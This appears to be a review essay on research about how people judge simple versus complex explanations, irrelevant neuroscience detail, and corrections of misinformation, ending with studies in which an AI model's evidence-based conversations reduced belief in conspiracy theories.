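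The first experiment asked readers whether each explanation was true, and they gave higher quality ratings to the ones they thought were true. But readers who can't check an explanation may still rate a false one highly. Someone who knows no astronomy might well rate "summer is hot because Earth's axis is tilted and because Earth is then nearer the Sun" above the tilt alone, because it offers two plausible reasons. Rating the statement doesn't require them to choose between tilt and distance, so high ratings for complex explanations don't show that people would believe a complex explanation over a simple one that contradicted it.

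Choice experiments have the opposite weakness, since their one-line options can't show how much a fuller account would have helped the complex side.

### Complex events and complex explanations

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) propose in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. On this view, people would want a simple explanation for an alien's two symptoms and a complex one for a national population trend. As a first check, they asked a new group of people to rate the complexity of Zemla's six questions. Zemla's participants had wanted more complex answers to the questions that the new group rated as more complex.

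The studies used four invented cases, including a university that was having a great year. Participants read either one sign of its success, such as entering a list of the top twenty universities (the simple version), or three (the complex version). In Study 1, 286 people predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 5.6 for the complex versions and 5.0 for the simple ones.

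In Study 2, 201 people wrote their own explanations. Judges who didn't know which version a writer had seen rated the explanations of complex events about half a point more complex on a 10-point scale than those of simpler events. The explanations of complex events were also longer, averaging 31 words against 26, but contained hardly any more causes (1.29 against 1.26). Writers given a more complex event elaborated on their causes instead of adding new ones.

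Study 3 came closest to directly testing whether people prefer explanations whose complexity matches that of the event. Each of 523 people read about two events, each with one of the explanations from Study 2, and rated how satisfying the explanations were. Each extra point of explanation complexity went with a rise in satisfaction of 0.24 points for simple events and 0.52 points for complex ones. People therefore preferred complex explanations even for simple events, where matching predicts the opposite, but the preference was stronger for complex events. Lim and Oppenheimer interpret this as "modest support" for matching, along with a general preference for complexity.

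In Study 3, "complexity" meant something close to length. Among the written explanations, the judges' complexity ratings correlated 0.87 with the number of words and only 0.45 with the number of causes. Nearly all the explanations that participants read had one or two causes. The result is therefore little evidence about whether people like more causes. Participants may have liked elaboration, or the care that a longer answer suggests its writer took. They may also have wanted all three details of a complex event explained, which a short answer may not do.

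To rule out the number of details as the reason for matching, Study 4 gave all 253 participants two details per event. The details were both good news, both bad news, or mixed. People expected a satisfying explanation of a mixed event to be more complex (5.7 against 5.2). That may just be sensible causal reasoning, because a university that improves in one way and declines in another is probably affected by more than one cause. The participants also didn't read any explanations, and only predicted what would satisfy them.

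Lim and Oppenheimer tried to find out why people match. They suspected that the cause was the trade-off between prior probability and fit that Johnson and colleagues propose. A preliminary test found that people see simple explanations as more probable and complex ones as fitting better, but Lim and Oppenheimer could not interpret the results of their follow-up studies.

### The feeling of having learned something

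Readers may like complex explanations because they feel they learn more from them. In Liquin and Lombrozo's *Motivated to learn* (2021), 184 adults each rated four answers from a children's reference book, on questions such as why some stars explode. As in the Reddit study, people were more satisfied with answers they considered more complex. But complexity no longer predicted satisfaction once the analysis included how much people thought they had learned, how much there was to learn from the answer, how useful it would be and a few other qualities. The coefficient for complexity was then 0.02, compared with 0.31 for how much there was to learn.

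When ordinary people call an explanation complex, they may therefore mostly mean that it contains a lot of information. The results of a second study, which used textbook explanations, fit this interpretation less well, because ratings on the simple-to-complex scale did make a separate contribution.

Liquin and Lombrozo also point out that studies tend to find a preference for complexity when participants rate it, and a preference for simplicity when researchers count causes. The Reddit study doesn't fit this pattern, because its researchers counted unexplained causes themselves and found that the count correlated positively with quality, even more strongly than rated complexity did. How simplicity is measured therefore can't fully explain the conflicting findings. The difference between rating explanations and choosing between them may explain some of the remaining conflict.

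People's sense of having learned something is also a poor guide to whether they have. In the second study, 396 people each read one textbook explanation, such as how the angle of the Sun affects the seasons, and then answered four multiple-choice questions about it. Their scores had no detectable relation to how satisfied they were or how much they thought they had learned. Because four questions are a crude test, 320 people in a third study also wrote down what they remembered. Their recall was slightly more accurate for explanations they found more satisfying, with a coefficient of 0.12.

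A fourth study, with 525 people, included bad explanations, some of them circular. Satisfaction was associated with better recall only for the good explanations, and that link was weak (0.08). Extra technical detail that explained nothing further made people more satisfied and more convinced that they had learned something relevant, but it didn't improve their recall.

The last study tested whether the feeling of learning produces satisfaction. Participants took a fake assessment that supposedly predicted which explanations they would learn most from, and then read explanations randomly labelled "high learning" or "low learning". They found an explanation more satisfying when it had the "high learning" label. Labels predicting high satisfaction also made another group think they had learned more. The explanations were the same under either label, so some of the satisfaction must have come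 from what people had been led to expect.

All these answers, except the bad explanations in the fourth study, were meant to teach specific information. The studies therefore don't show how satisfying people find an explanation that is clear, informative and false.

### Conspiracy theories and factual accounts

In *The Compelling Complexity of Conspiracy Theories*, Marsh, Coachys and Kleinberg collected ratings of false explanations. They took conspiracy theories about ten topics from public websites and paired each with a factual account. In one pair, the conspiracy theory was that the British state murdered Princess Diana to prevent a scandal, and the factual account described a drunk driver, prescription drugs and pursuing photographers. Each of 192 people read one version for each topic and rated its complexity and then its believability from 0 to 100.

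People rated the conspiracy theories as slightly more complex than the factual accounts (46 against 41) and much less believable (36 against 70), so a false explanation can seem more complex than a true one. In a second experiment, 200 people read new conspiracy theories that had the same number of parts and the same causal structure as the factual accounts. One claimed that the Soviet government had paid for the cartoon *The Jetsons* as propaganda, while the matching factual account described an American effort to raise spirits during the Cold War. Participants still rated the conspiracy theories more complex (41 against 33), although they hardly believed them (15 against 78). Marsh and colleagues suggest that a secret plot implies a web of further events that the explanation doesn't mention, so counting the stated causes may underestimate how complex an explanation seems.

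The complexity of conspiracy theories correlated with their believability, at 0.45 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. For factual accounts, the correlation was about −0.13 in both experiments and not statistically significant. Marsh and colleagues conclude that people find more complex conspiracy theories more believable, and propose that simplifying the theories might make them less convincing.

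Their analysis doesn't directly support that conclusion. They averaged each person's ratings across all the conspiracy theories that person read, then compared people. The correlation therefore means that people who saw conspiracy theories as more complex overall also believed them more overall, not that the more complex theories were more believable. Belief could also lead people to see more complexity, since someone who takes a plot seriously may think about how it would have worked, while a sceptic dismisses it as crude.

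Some people may have a greater taste for complexity. The later preprint *People who endorse implausible conspiracy theories prefer complexity to simplicity* reports two studies, with 246 and 794 people, in which those who endorsed implausible conspiracy theories also preferred complex explanations of other things. The researchers propose that complex explanations appeal to these people because they can account for every detail and so leave less uncertainty. That flexibility is also why overcomplicated statistical theories tend to predict badly.

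## Experiments that add mechanisms, length or irrelevant detail

The joined answers about China's population had more causes than either of their parts, but they were also about twice as long. To find out what readers like about a fuller explanation, experimenters have to add one feature at a time. Some have added mechanisms, while others have added material that explains nothing, such as padding, brain scans or a meaningless equation, to see whether ratings still rise.

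### Saying how a cause works

Zemla and colleagues studied mechanisms in five experiments in 2023. When explanations included mechanisms, people kept less closely to the rule that an explanation should name as few causes as possible. Zemla and colleagues conclude that mechanisms are one factor that weakens the preference for fewer causes, which doesn't imply that mechanisms generally reverse it. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo group this work with the alien and clock problems.

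The proposed reason is that people often compare explanations by how likely each is to be correct when no mechanism is given, but a mechanism lets them also consider how well they now understand what happened. An explanation with more causes has more causal links to describe. This reasoning fits explanations of a single outcome, such as rising tuition fees, but it fits the alien problem less well because one disease that causes two symptoms has as many links to describe as two diseases that cause one each.

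Learning how a cause works doesn't show that it is more common. A doctor on Zorg who learns how a Humel infection turns skin purple learns nothing about how many aliens have the infection. If the infection always causes spots, knowing the mechanism can't raise the likelihood of the spots either, so it gives no reason to switch from one disease to two. Outside such problems, a mechanism can be evidence. Some readers of the smothering case rejected an explanation because they doubted that a proposed cause could have produced an injury, and a convincing mechanism would have removed that doubt.

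But a false explanation can come with a sound mechanism. Sunlight spreads out as it travels, so a planet receives more of it when it is closer to the Sun. The strength of sunlight falls with the square of the distance, so NASA's figures for Earth's farthest and nearest points (in millions of miles) give a ratio of:

(94.5 / 91.4)² ≈ 1.07

Earth receives about 7% more sunlight at its nearest point to the Sun than at its farthest. The mechanism in the distance explanation of the seasons is therefore real, but its effect is greatest in January, when the Northern Hemisphere has winter.

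Wang and Zhu (2019), in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, propose that people want just enough causes for the mechanism to work. They told 40 Chinese college students about a sailboat that drifted to one place in the current and, on another occasion, ended up somewhere else after a wind rose. When asked why it reached the second place and not the first, 30 students chose the current and the wind together, 6 chose the wind alone, and 4 chose the current, the wind and the boat itself. Another 40 students heard only about the windy journey, and 31 of them chose the current and the wind, while 9 chose all three.

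So most students stopped at two causes when a third was available. The first group may not have needed two, because the current was the same on both journeys and the wind alone reasonably explains why the boat ended up in one place and not the other.

A second experiment described no mechanism. In one example, a stone breaks a pane of glass but a piece of tofu doesn't. Most of the 80 students still chose a joint answer, such as attributing the break to both the stone and the glass. Wang and Zhu suggest that people fill in a vague mechanism when nobody gives them one. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to test, because the theory then predicts the same answer whether or not the experimenter supplies a mechanism.

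### The curse of knowledge and the frontal lobe

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and her colleagues tested whether people are more satisfied by explanations that contain irrelevant scientific detail. One of their 18 topics was the "curse of knowledge". People who know a fact, such as that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, overestimate how many others know it. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the explanations with slight edits. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching their point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

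Each explanation also had a version with the irrelevant neuroscience claim that brain scans show the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge. The claim gives a location in the brain but doesn't explain why people overestimate.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the neuroscience was included.

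The students seemed even more attracted to the neuroscience than the novices were, but the comparison isn't fair because each student rated explanations with and without neuroscience, while each novice saw only one kind. A later meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies, found stronger effects when the same people see both kinds. Given this difference and the small sample of 22 students, the result is weak evidence that a little training makes people more attracted to irrelevant neuroscience.

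### Padding, forced choices and jargon

The explanations with neuroscience were also longer. To separate the effect of neuroscience from that of length, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, made long and short versions of both kinds by padding the plain explanations with superfluous psychological wording and trimming the ones with neuroscience. In Study 1, 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers rated explanations of four phenomena from −3 (very unsatisfying) to 3 (very satisfying).

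Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without averaged 0.11. The two effects were independent, so length alone can't explain the appeal of neuroscience. The Reddit study had also found that longer answers got higher ratings, but that may be because better writers write more. This experiment avoids that problem because the researchers lengthened the explanations themselves, using words that added no useful information.

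Still, the quality of the explanation mattered more than either padding or neuroscience. Good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13, a gap of 0.71. If the effects are additive, adding both padding and neuroscience to a bad explanation would close about 0.45 points of its gap with a short, good explanation without neuroscience.

The effect of length was also uneven. It was close to zero for two of the four phenomena and statistically significant for only one. Women rated long explanations higher than short ones (0.38 against −0.03), but men didn't (0.27 against 0.33). Weisberg and her co-authors had no explanation for this difference. It may be a fluke, but it is a reason not to assume that padding an explanation generally raises its rating.

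In Study 2, 260 people chose between a good and a bad explanation of the same phenomenon, or said the two were equal. The table shows how often they picked the good one.

| Explanations that contained neuroscience | Choices of the good explanation |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

Adding neuroscience to both explanations did not make people worse at choosing the good one. When only the bad explanation contained neuroscience, people chose the good one less often, though still more than the third of the time expected from guessing among three answers. This drop occurred mainly among the undergraduates. The online workers did about as well when only the bad explanation contained neuroscience as when neither did.

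Participants also gave reasons for their choices. In 84% of the reasons that mentioned the brain, they counted it in the explanation's favour. One person wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others complained that naming a brain area shows where something happens but not why.

Study 3 tested whether jargon affects how people rate explanations. Some people read explanations with plain terms such as "brain scans", while others read about "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". The two groups gave nearly identical ratings, averaging about 0.29, so technical terms added nothing to a plain mention of the brain. People who read no neuroscience gave lower ratings, averaging −0.03, but this comparison is weaker because Weisberg and colleagues took that group from Study 1. Unlike the other two groups, its members did not have to justify their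 ratings or pass an attention check.

Irrelevant neuroscience may appeal to people because they mistake it for a cause. Weisberg and colleagues noticed that it had more effect when the wording tied it to the outcome, as in a claim that the parietal lobe governed babies' expectations. It had little effect for one phenomenon where it was in a separate sentence. If readers treat the brain area as another cause, or as part of a mechanism, their apparent preference for scientific language may partly be the preference for more causes that Zemla and colleagues found.

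### Testosterone and head-bobbing lizards

In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor asked whether this attraction is limited to explanations that mention the brain. Neuroscience describes the parts and processes underlying psychology, as chemistry does for biology and physics for chemistry. People may like any "reductive explanation", the researchers' term for one that refers to a more fundamental science.

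The study covered six fields, from social science down to physics. Its 259 participants rated good and bad explanations, with or without irrelevant information from the next science down. The four explanations of each phenomenon differed in length by at most four words. Explanations with the added information received an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without it. The effect was clear for psychology and only marginally significant for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. But in social science, psychological detail lowered the average rating from 1.13 to 0.90.

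Prestige doesn't fully explain this pattern. Participants gave neuroscience a higher combined score for rigour, difficulty and prestige than biology. If prestige alone caused the pattern, adding biology to an explanation in neuroscience should have lowered its ratings, but they rose slightly.

One example also suggests that the added information was sometimes relevant. Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but they also do it when other males are near. The good explanation is that they are defending territory and head-bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one is that they are seeking mates and head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive version of each adds that aggressive behaviour is associated with testosterone and other hormones. In the bad explanation, this is the first mention of aggression, so a reader could correctly infer from it that the lizards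 are being aggressive, and sensibly rate the explanation higher.

Experts had approved the materials as non-explanatory, but the researchers later took this kind of criticism seriously. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) asked 82 people which research methods would help to answer questions from five of the fields, without showing them any explanations. People mostly chose methods from the field itself or from the one immediately below it. They were especially likely to choose brain research for psychological questions, and they judged more methods useful for neuroscience than for other fields. So people don't assume that physics explains everything best, and their choices were mostly reasonable. Asking for neuroscience evidence on a psychological question isn't a mistake in itself, but it is a mistake to be satisfied by a mention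 of the brain that doesn't answer the question.

### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, ran a similar test with mathematics. All 200 participants had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. They judged the quality of the research in two published abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. One abstract had an added sentence from an unrelated paper. Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) quotes the sentence, which presents an equation full of undefined symbols as a model "developed to describe sequential effects".

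People tended to rate an abstract higher when it included the equation. According to the abstract reprinted in Improbable Research's *Non-Math Academics Tend to Be Impressed by Equations* (2012), this did not happen among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. Splitting 200 people by subject leaves fairly small groups, so the study could have missed a weak effect among these people.

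The participants were rating research rather than an explanation, and an equation is often a fair sign of careful quantitative work. Readers who can't follow the mathematics have to guess whether it means anything, and in a published abstract it usually does. But they will be wrong to assume so when someone has added the equation to impress.

### Replications and failures

Later studies have mostly confirmed that irrelevant neuroscience raises ratings. *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, describes the effects as typically small or moderate. Neuroscience affected people's satisfaction and sense of understanding more than it affected how convincing they found the material or what verdicts mock jurors gave. It did not change how much people actually understood.

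Pictures of the brain seem to add little or nothing to the credibility of the text they accompany, although an influential 2008 study had suggested that they do. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. After combining their data with the original results, they found that an image had little or no effect. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, also found little support for the idea that brain images unduly influence people, and pointed out that a scan may persuade people because it conveys information.

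Some confirmations are weaker evidence than they seem. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, criticised a study of articles about education in which the versions with neuroscience were also longer and had more pictures, so readers could have been responding to the neuroscience, the length or the pictures.

Väth and colleagues have the longest series of results. From 2008 to 2022, they had biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. They collected 887 ratings, leaving out two years of online teaching.

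| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here, adding neuroscience barely improved the bad explanation but made the good one much less satisfying, so the good explanation's lead fell from 0.87 points to 0.21. Results varied widely between classes, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings.

Väth and colleagues then used all 18 topics in an online study of 430 people, ranging from people without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. In the fitted model, the benefit disappears slightly above the level of a science degree, and people with a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field give explanations lower ratings when neuroscience is added. The neuroscience raised less expert readers' ratings even though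 the researchers always put it in a separate sentence, so keeping it apart from the explanation doesn't reliably stop it from swaying readers.

On average, participants rated good explanations 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. This gap, however, did not grow detectably with expertise, and some experts rated a mere restatement of the finding 2 or 3. Ratings differed between topics by about as much as they did between good and bad explanations, which makes any study with only a few topics less reliable.

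The broader claim about reductive explanations has held up less well. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments, with methods and analyses set in advance. Their materials were similar or identical to the original ones, but they found no effect of reductive jargon. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. A weaker effect is plausible, because the original effect was clear only for psychology, marginal for four other fields and reversed for social science. Väth and colleagues saw no systematic change among their students over 14 years, though they tested only neuroscience and only one topic.

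### Long words and exact details

Difficult language can lower readers' opinions of a writer, even if scientific language is attractive. Oppenheimer, who later worked on complexity matching, found this in experiments published in 2006. In one, he replaced words in graduate-school applicants' essays with the longest synonyms he could find in a thesaurus, and readers were less willing to admit applicants whose essays had the longer words. In another, people read one of two translations of the same passage by Descartes, and those who read the simpler one thought the author more intelligent. A hard-to-read font also lowered opinions of the author, which suggests that readers blamed the writer for the effort of reading.

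These results are compatible with the neuroscience studies. A longer synonym makes a sentence harder to read without adding information, whereas the sentence about the frontal lobe is easy to read and seems to add a fact. Oppenheimer's readers were also judging authors, while Weisberg's were judging explanations. Together, the results suggest that a detail appeals to people when it seems informative and is easy to follow. The comparison between "brain scans" and "fMRI scans" also indicates that merely sounding learned isn't enough.

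In 2017, Bechlivanidis led the Reddit study's researchers in experiments on another kind of detail. Some philosophers hold that an explanation improves when it omits whatever made no difference to the outcome. Suppose a bridge that can bear 40 tonnes collapses under a 52-tonne lorry carrying gravel. On this view, "the lorry was over the weight limit" is a better explanation than "the lorry weighed 52 tonnes and was carrying gravel", because the bridge would also have collapsed under a 45-tonne lorry full of bricks.

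Participants generally disagreed. They rated explanations with concrete details above abstract ones, and often didn't rate an explanation lower for including causally irrelevant details. But they did give lower ratings to concrete explanations that didn't convey the property that mattered. In the bridge example, they would presumably object to "a lorry carrying gravel drove onto it", which is concrete but doesn't mention the weight.

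A concrete explanation is usually more likely to be wrong than a general one. By the conjunction rule, the claim that a lorry weighed 52 tonnes can't be more probable than the claim that it was over the weight limit, because every 52-tonne lorry is over the limit. Someone choosing between a vague account and a precise one should therefore want a reason beyond the figure itself to trust the extra precision, such as a witness having read the weight off the lorry's papers.

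### Size of the effects

The next table compares the effects of different additions with how much higher people rated good explanations than bad ones. All ratings are on scales from −3 to 3.

| Addition | Study | Without | With | Lead of good explanations over bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Weisberg and colleagues, Study 1 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Irrelevant neuroscience | Weisberg and colleagues, Study 1 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
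| Technical terms in place of plain ones | Weisberg and colleagues, Study 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Irrelevant detail from a lower-level science | Hopkins and colleagues | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.23 |

The last column also roughly measures the effect of a real mechanism, because good explanations in these studies gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones restated it or added something irrelevant. Giving a reason had about three times the effect of padding in the first study, and more than five times the effect of lower-level detail in the last. As the researchers saw it, none of these experiments varied the number of causes. Evidence about the number of causes still comes mainly from the choice experiments and from the joined answers, where each extra cause also added words.

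Neither padding nor irrelevant science helps readers tell good explanations from bad, and irrelevant science can make it harder. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, online workers rated good explanations 1.19 points higher than bad ones without the lower-level detail, and 0.81 points higher with it. The gap did not clearly narrow among undergraduates. Comparing explanations side by side helps to some extent, since Weisberg's participants chose well when both explanations mentioned the brain. They did worst when the empty explanation had irrelevant detail that the good one lacked.

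Asking for a mechanism helps people reject explanations that only restate the finding, because a restatement contains no mechanism. A reader who knows no psychology can still notice that "people are worse at judging what others know" gives no reason for the curse of knowledge. Asking for a mechanism would not help a reader reject the distance explanation of the seasons, whose mechanism is sound. The reader would need to know facts that the explanation leaves out.

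## Simple false claims against detailed corrections

Studies of misinformation regularly compare a false answer with a true one, which few experiments on simplicity and detail do. Typically, people read a false claim and then a correction, which tends to be longer because it has to explain both what is wrong and what is right. For years, the standard advice was that such a correction could easily be too long.

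### Three arguments or twelve

In Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook Part 3* (2011), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky advised people who correct myths to use fewer arguments, warning that "a simple myth is more cognitively attractive than an over-complicated correction". They reported that corrections with three arguments weakened a myth, while corrections with twelve strengthened it, and called this the "overkill backfire effect". A review led by Lewandowsky (2012) repeated the advice.

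The evidence for the warning was indirect. Cook and Lewandowsky relied on a 2007 review by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues, which drew on experiments in which people had to think of the arguments themselves. People can easily list two ways a war could have ended differently, but if they have to list ten, they soon run out and may take the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended any other way. Readers given twelve ready-made arguments may get bored, but they don't have this difficulty.

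Ullrich Ecker, Lewandowsky and two colleagues tested the warning directly in 2019. In three experiments, people read doubtful claims followed by either two counterarguments or four to six. The larger number reduced belief at least as much as the smaller one, and sometimes more. Irrelevant counterarguments did not reduce belief, so people weren't simply counting. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, which Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker co-wrote, dropped the warning. It described the 2019 study as the only direct test of the idea and concluded that giving more counterarguments generally works better, provided they are relevant. The experiments used no more than six counterarguments, so a much longer list, such as twelve, might still do worse.

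Using weak arguments is a more plausible danger than using many arguments. In one experiment in *The paradox of argument strength*, people who read a single strong argument for building a railway rated the project 3.75 on average. Those who also read three weak arguments rated it 3.47, and those who read only the weak ones rated it 2.70. People seem to have averaged the arguments instead of adding them up. But in an earlier experiment in the same paper, on a different topic, weak arguments added to the effect of a strong one, so including weak arguments in a good case may weaken it but doesn't always.

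### Denials and reasons

In 2020, Ecker and three colleagues compared a simple "false" label with a refutation of at most 140 characters, the original length limit of a tweet. According to a summary by Flynn and Li, both reduced belief in false claims. The refutations reduced belief more than the label did after a week, but not after a day. At both delays, the refutations also made people less likely to reason as if the claim were true.

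A refutation can be much longer than the false claim and still work. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes a refutation of about ten pages that reduced belief in myths about autism treatments. The text also included warnings, graphics and training in how people mistake coincidence for cause, so its success can't be attributed to its length.

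Explaining why a claim is false sometimes reduces belief in it no more than simply calling it false. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of attempts to correct myths about the brain, describes a study by Lithander and colleagues that compared three corrections. One group read only the myth and the words "This statement is false", a second also read an explanation averaging 56 words, and a third read the explanation and saw a picture. All three corrections reduced belief about equally, and their effects were still similar a month later. The reviewers found this "highly puzzling" because they had expected people to need a reason.

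The broader evidence favours giving a correction. In *Debunking*, Sally Chan and colleagues (2017) combined results from 52 samples with 6,878 people. The debunking effect compares people who read misinformation and a correction with people who read only the misinformation. The persistence effect compares the corrected people with people who never read the misinformation, to measure how much of its influence remains. Depending on the method of analysis, the debunking effect was between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations, and the persistence effect was between 0.75 and 1.06. Corrections therefore worked well, but the misinformation still had a substantial influence.

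In the meta-analysis, more detailed corrections went with larger debunking effects, but also with greater persistence of the misinformation. Both can occur if experimenters write more detailed corrections for more convincing misinformation. Suppose people who never hear a claim give it a belief of 10 out of 100. A weak false story raises this to 50, and a brief correction lowers it to 30. A stronger story raises it to 80, and a detailed correction lowers it to 40. The detailed correction removes 40 points instead of 20, but leaves belief 30 points above the original level instead of 20. Detail could also help preserve a false claim by repeating it. The meta-analysis compared different experiments, so it can't show which explanation is right.

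The distinction between the two effects later caused a dispute. Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis of misinformation about science reported an average effect close to zero, which critics took to mean that corrections fail. *Reply To Colada 127*, by Chan and Albarracín, reports the two effects separately. Corrections improved beliefs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50 standard deviations, but corrected people's beliefs remained 0.34 standard deviations worse than those of people who had never read the misinformation. The average was near zero because it combined this gain with the remaining loss. Anyone judging whether a correction works therefore has to specify the comparison.

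### What started the fire

A false claim is harder to correct if it explains something. In a 1994 experiment, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. People who read the correction still tended to mention the materials when asked, for example, what could have caused the explosions. Ecker (2021) notes that the correction in this experiment had no effect, though it came from a police officer investigating the fire. Later experiments have usually found that a bare correction helps, but only partly.

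In Johnson and Seifert's experiment, people who were corrected immediately used the false information about as often as people who were corrected later and had more time to build on it. In a conference paper, they also compared presenting flammable materials as a possible cause of the fire with mentioning the same materials in passing. People relied on the discredited information only when it offered a cause.

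Supplying a different cause, such as arson, reduced the influence of the false one. A bare denial leaves the smoke and explosions unexplained, and readers of the Reddit answers also disliked explanations with gaps. Similarly, someone told only that distance from the Sun doesn't cause summer still needs an explanation, which the tilt of the Earth's axis provides.

Bayes' rule suggests another reason, which doesn't require people to be irrational. Readers may not fully trust a correction. Suppose someone who has read it thinks there is still a 5% chance that the closet contained paint. Paint would produce smoke and explosions like these 80% of the time, and without paint, they would occur in only 4% of fires. The probability that there was paint, given the smoke and explosions, is then:

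(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.51

A reader who doubts the correction only slightly would therefore be right to consider paint as likely as not. Now suppose that investigators find petrol-soaked rags, so that similar smoke and explosions would occur 60% of the time even without paint:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07

The replacement cause lowers the probability of paint from about 51% to 7%, even without further information about the closet. Ecker likewise argues that theories of why false information persists have paid too little attention to whether people believe the correction.

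This may also help explain the puzzle about brain myths. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is a typical myth, and it isn't usually offered as an explanation of anything. Denying it leaves nothing unexplained, so readers may have less need for an explanation.

### The appeal of easy science

The evidence so far suggests that true answers don't need to be short. But readers may also find a text more convincing because it is easy to understand. *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) compared laypeople's responses to easier and harder versions of arguments for scientific claims. After reading the easier versions, people agreed more with the claims and were more willing to rely on their own judgment. *Easy to Understand but Difficult to Decide* (Bromme, Britt and colleagues, 2013) found that presenting the subject as controversial didn't weaken the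 effect of easy text on people's willingness to judge for themselves.

The effect also appears with real articles. The Psychologist describes a 2017 study in which Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues gave 73 German adults articles on science. People agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their judgments after reading articles written for the public than after reading articles written for experts. According to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, they also felt less need to consult someone who knew more. The researchers suggest that simplified articles give readers the impression of "having already obtained a fairly complete picture". But popular articles also tend to leave out qualifications and uncertainty, so people may have responded partly to bolder claims, not just easier language.

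None of these studies set an easy false text against a difficult true one. Ease could help the true side just as much if the truth can be written simply, but that may not be enough. In a later experiment by Scharrer and colleagues (2021), easy text increased people's reliance on their own judgment only when the claim agreed with what they already believed. Someone who thinks summer comes from the Earth being closer to the Sun could therefore feel able to judge an easy text making that claim, yet feel unsure about an equally easy text explaining that the Earth's tilt causes summer.

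Feeling unsure is useful to someone who can ask an astronomer, but less useful to someone who has to choose between the two answers alone and may then prefer the one that caused no doubt.

### Long conversations about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories seem a hard test for detailed corrections, since many psychologists have argued that people hold such beliefs to meet emotional or social needs and therefore resist evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss a theory of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. Each person described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Over several messages, the model tried to rebut that person's reasons, and the person then rated their belief again. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect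 was still there two months later.

These conversations were long and full of facts, but they were also polite, personal and interactive, and any of these features could have changed people's minds. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) therefore reports two experiments with 2,193 people that removed or changed one feature at a time. The table gives the average fall in belief for the main conditions.

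| Experiment | What the participant received | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usual conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI told to be as brief as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| 1 | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
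| 2 | Usual conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | One message written for that person | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

The effect clearly weakened only when the model was instructed not to use evidence and reasoning. The model then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. This instruction removed facts, sources and precise reasoning at once, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most.

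Halving the length of the conversations didn't weaken the effect. The AI wrote 588 words on average in the brief conversations and 1,226 in the usual ones. The researchers caution that each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the usual effect. But the 95% interval for the difference between the brief and usual conversations ran from 1.5 points in favour of the longer ones to 6.9 in favour of the shorter ones, so a large loss from brevity is unlikely.

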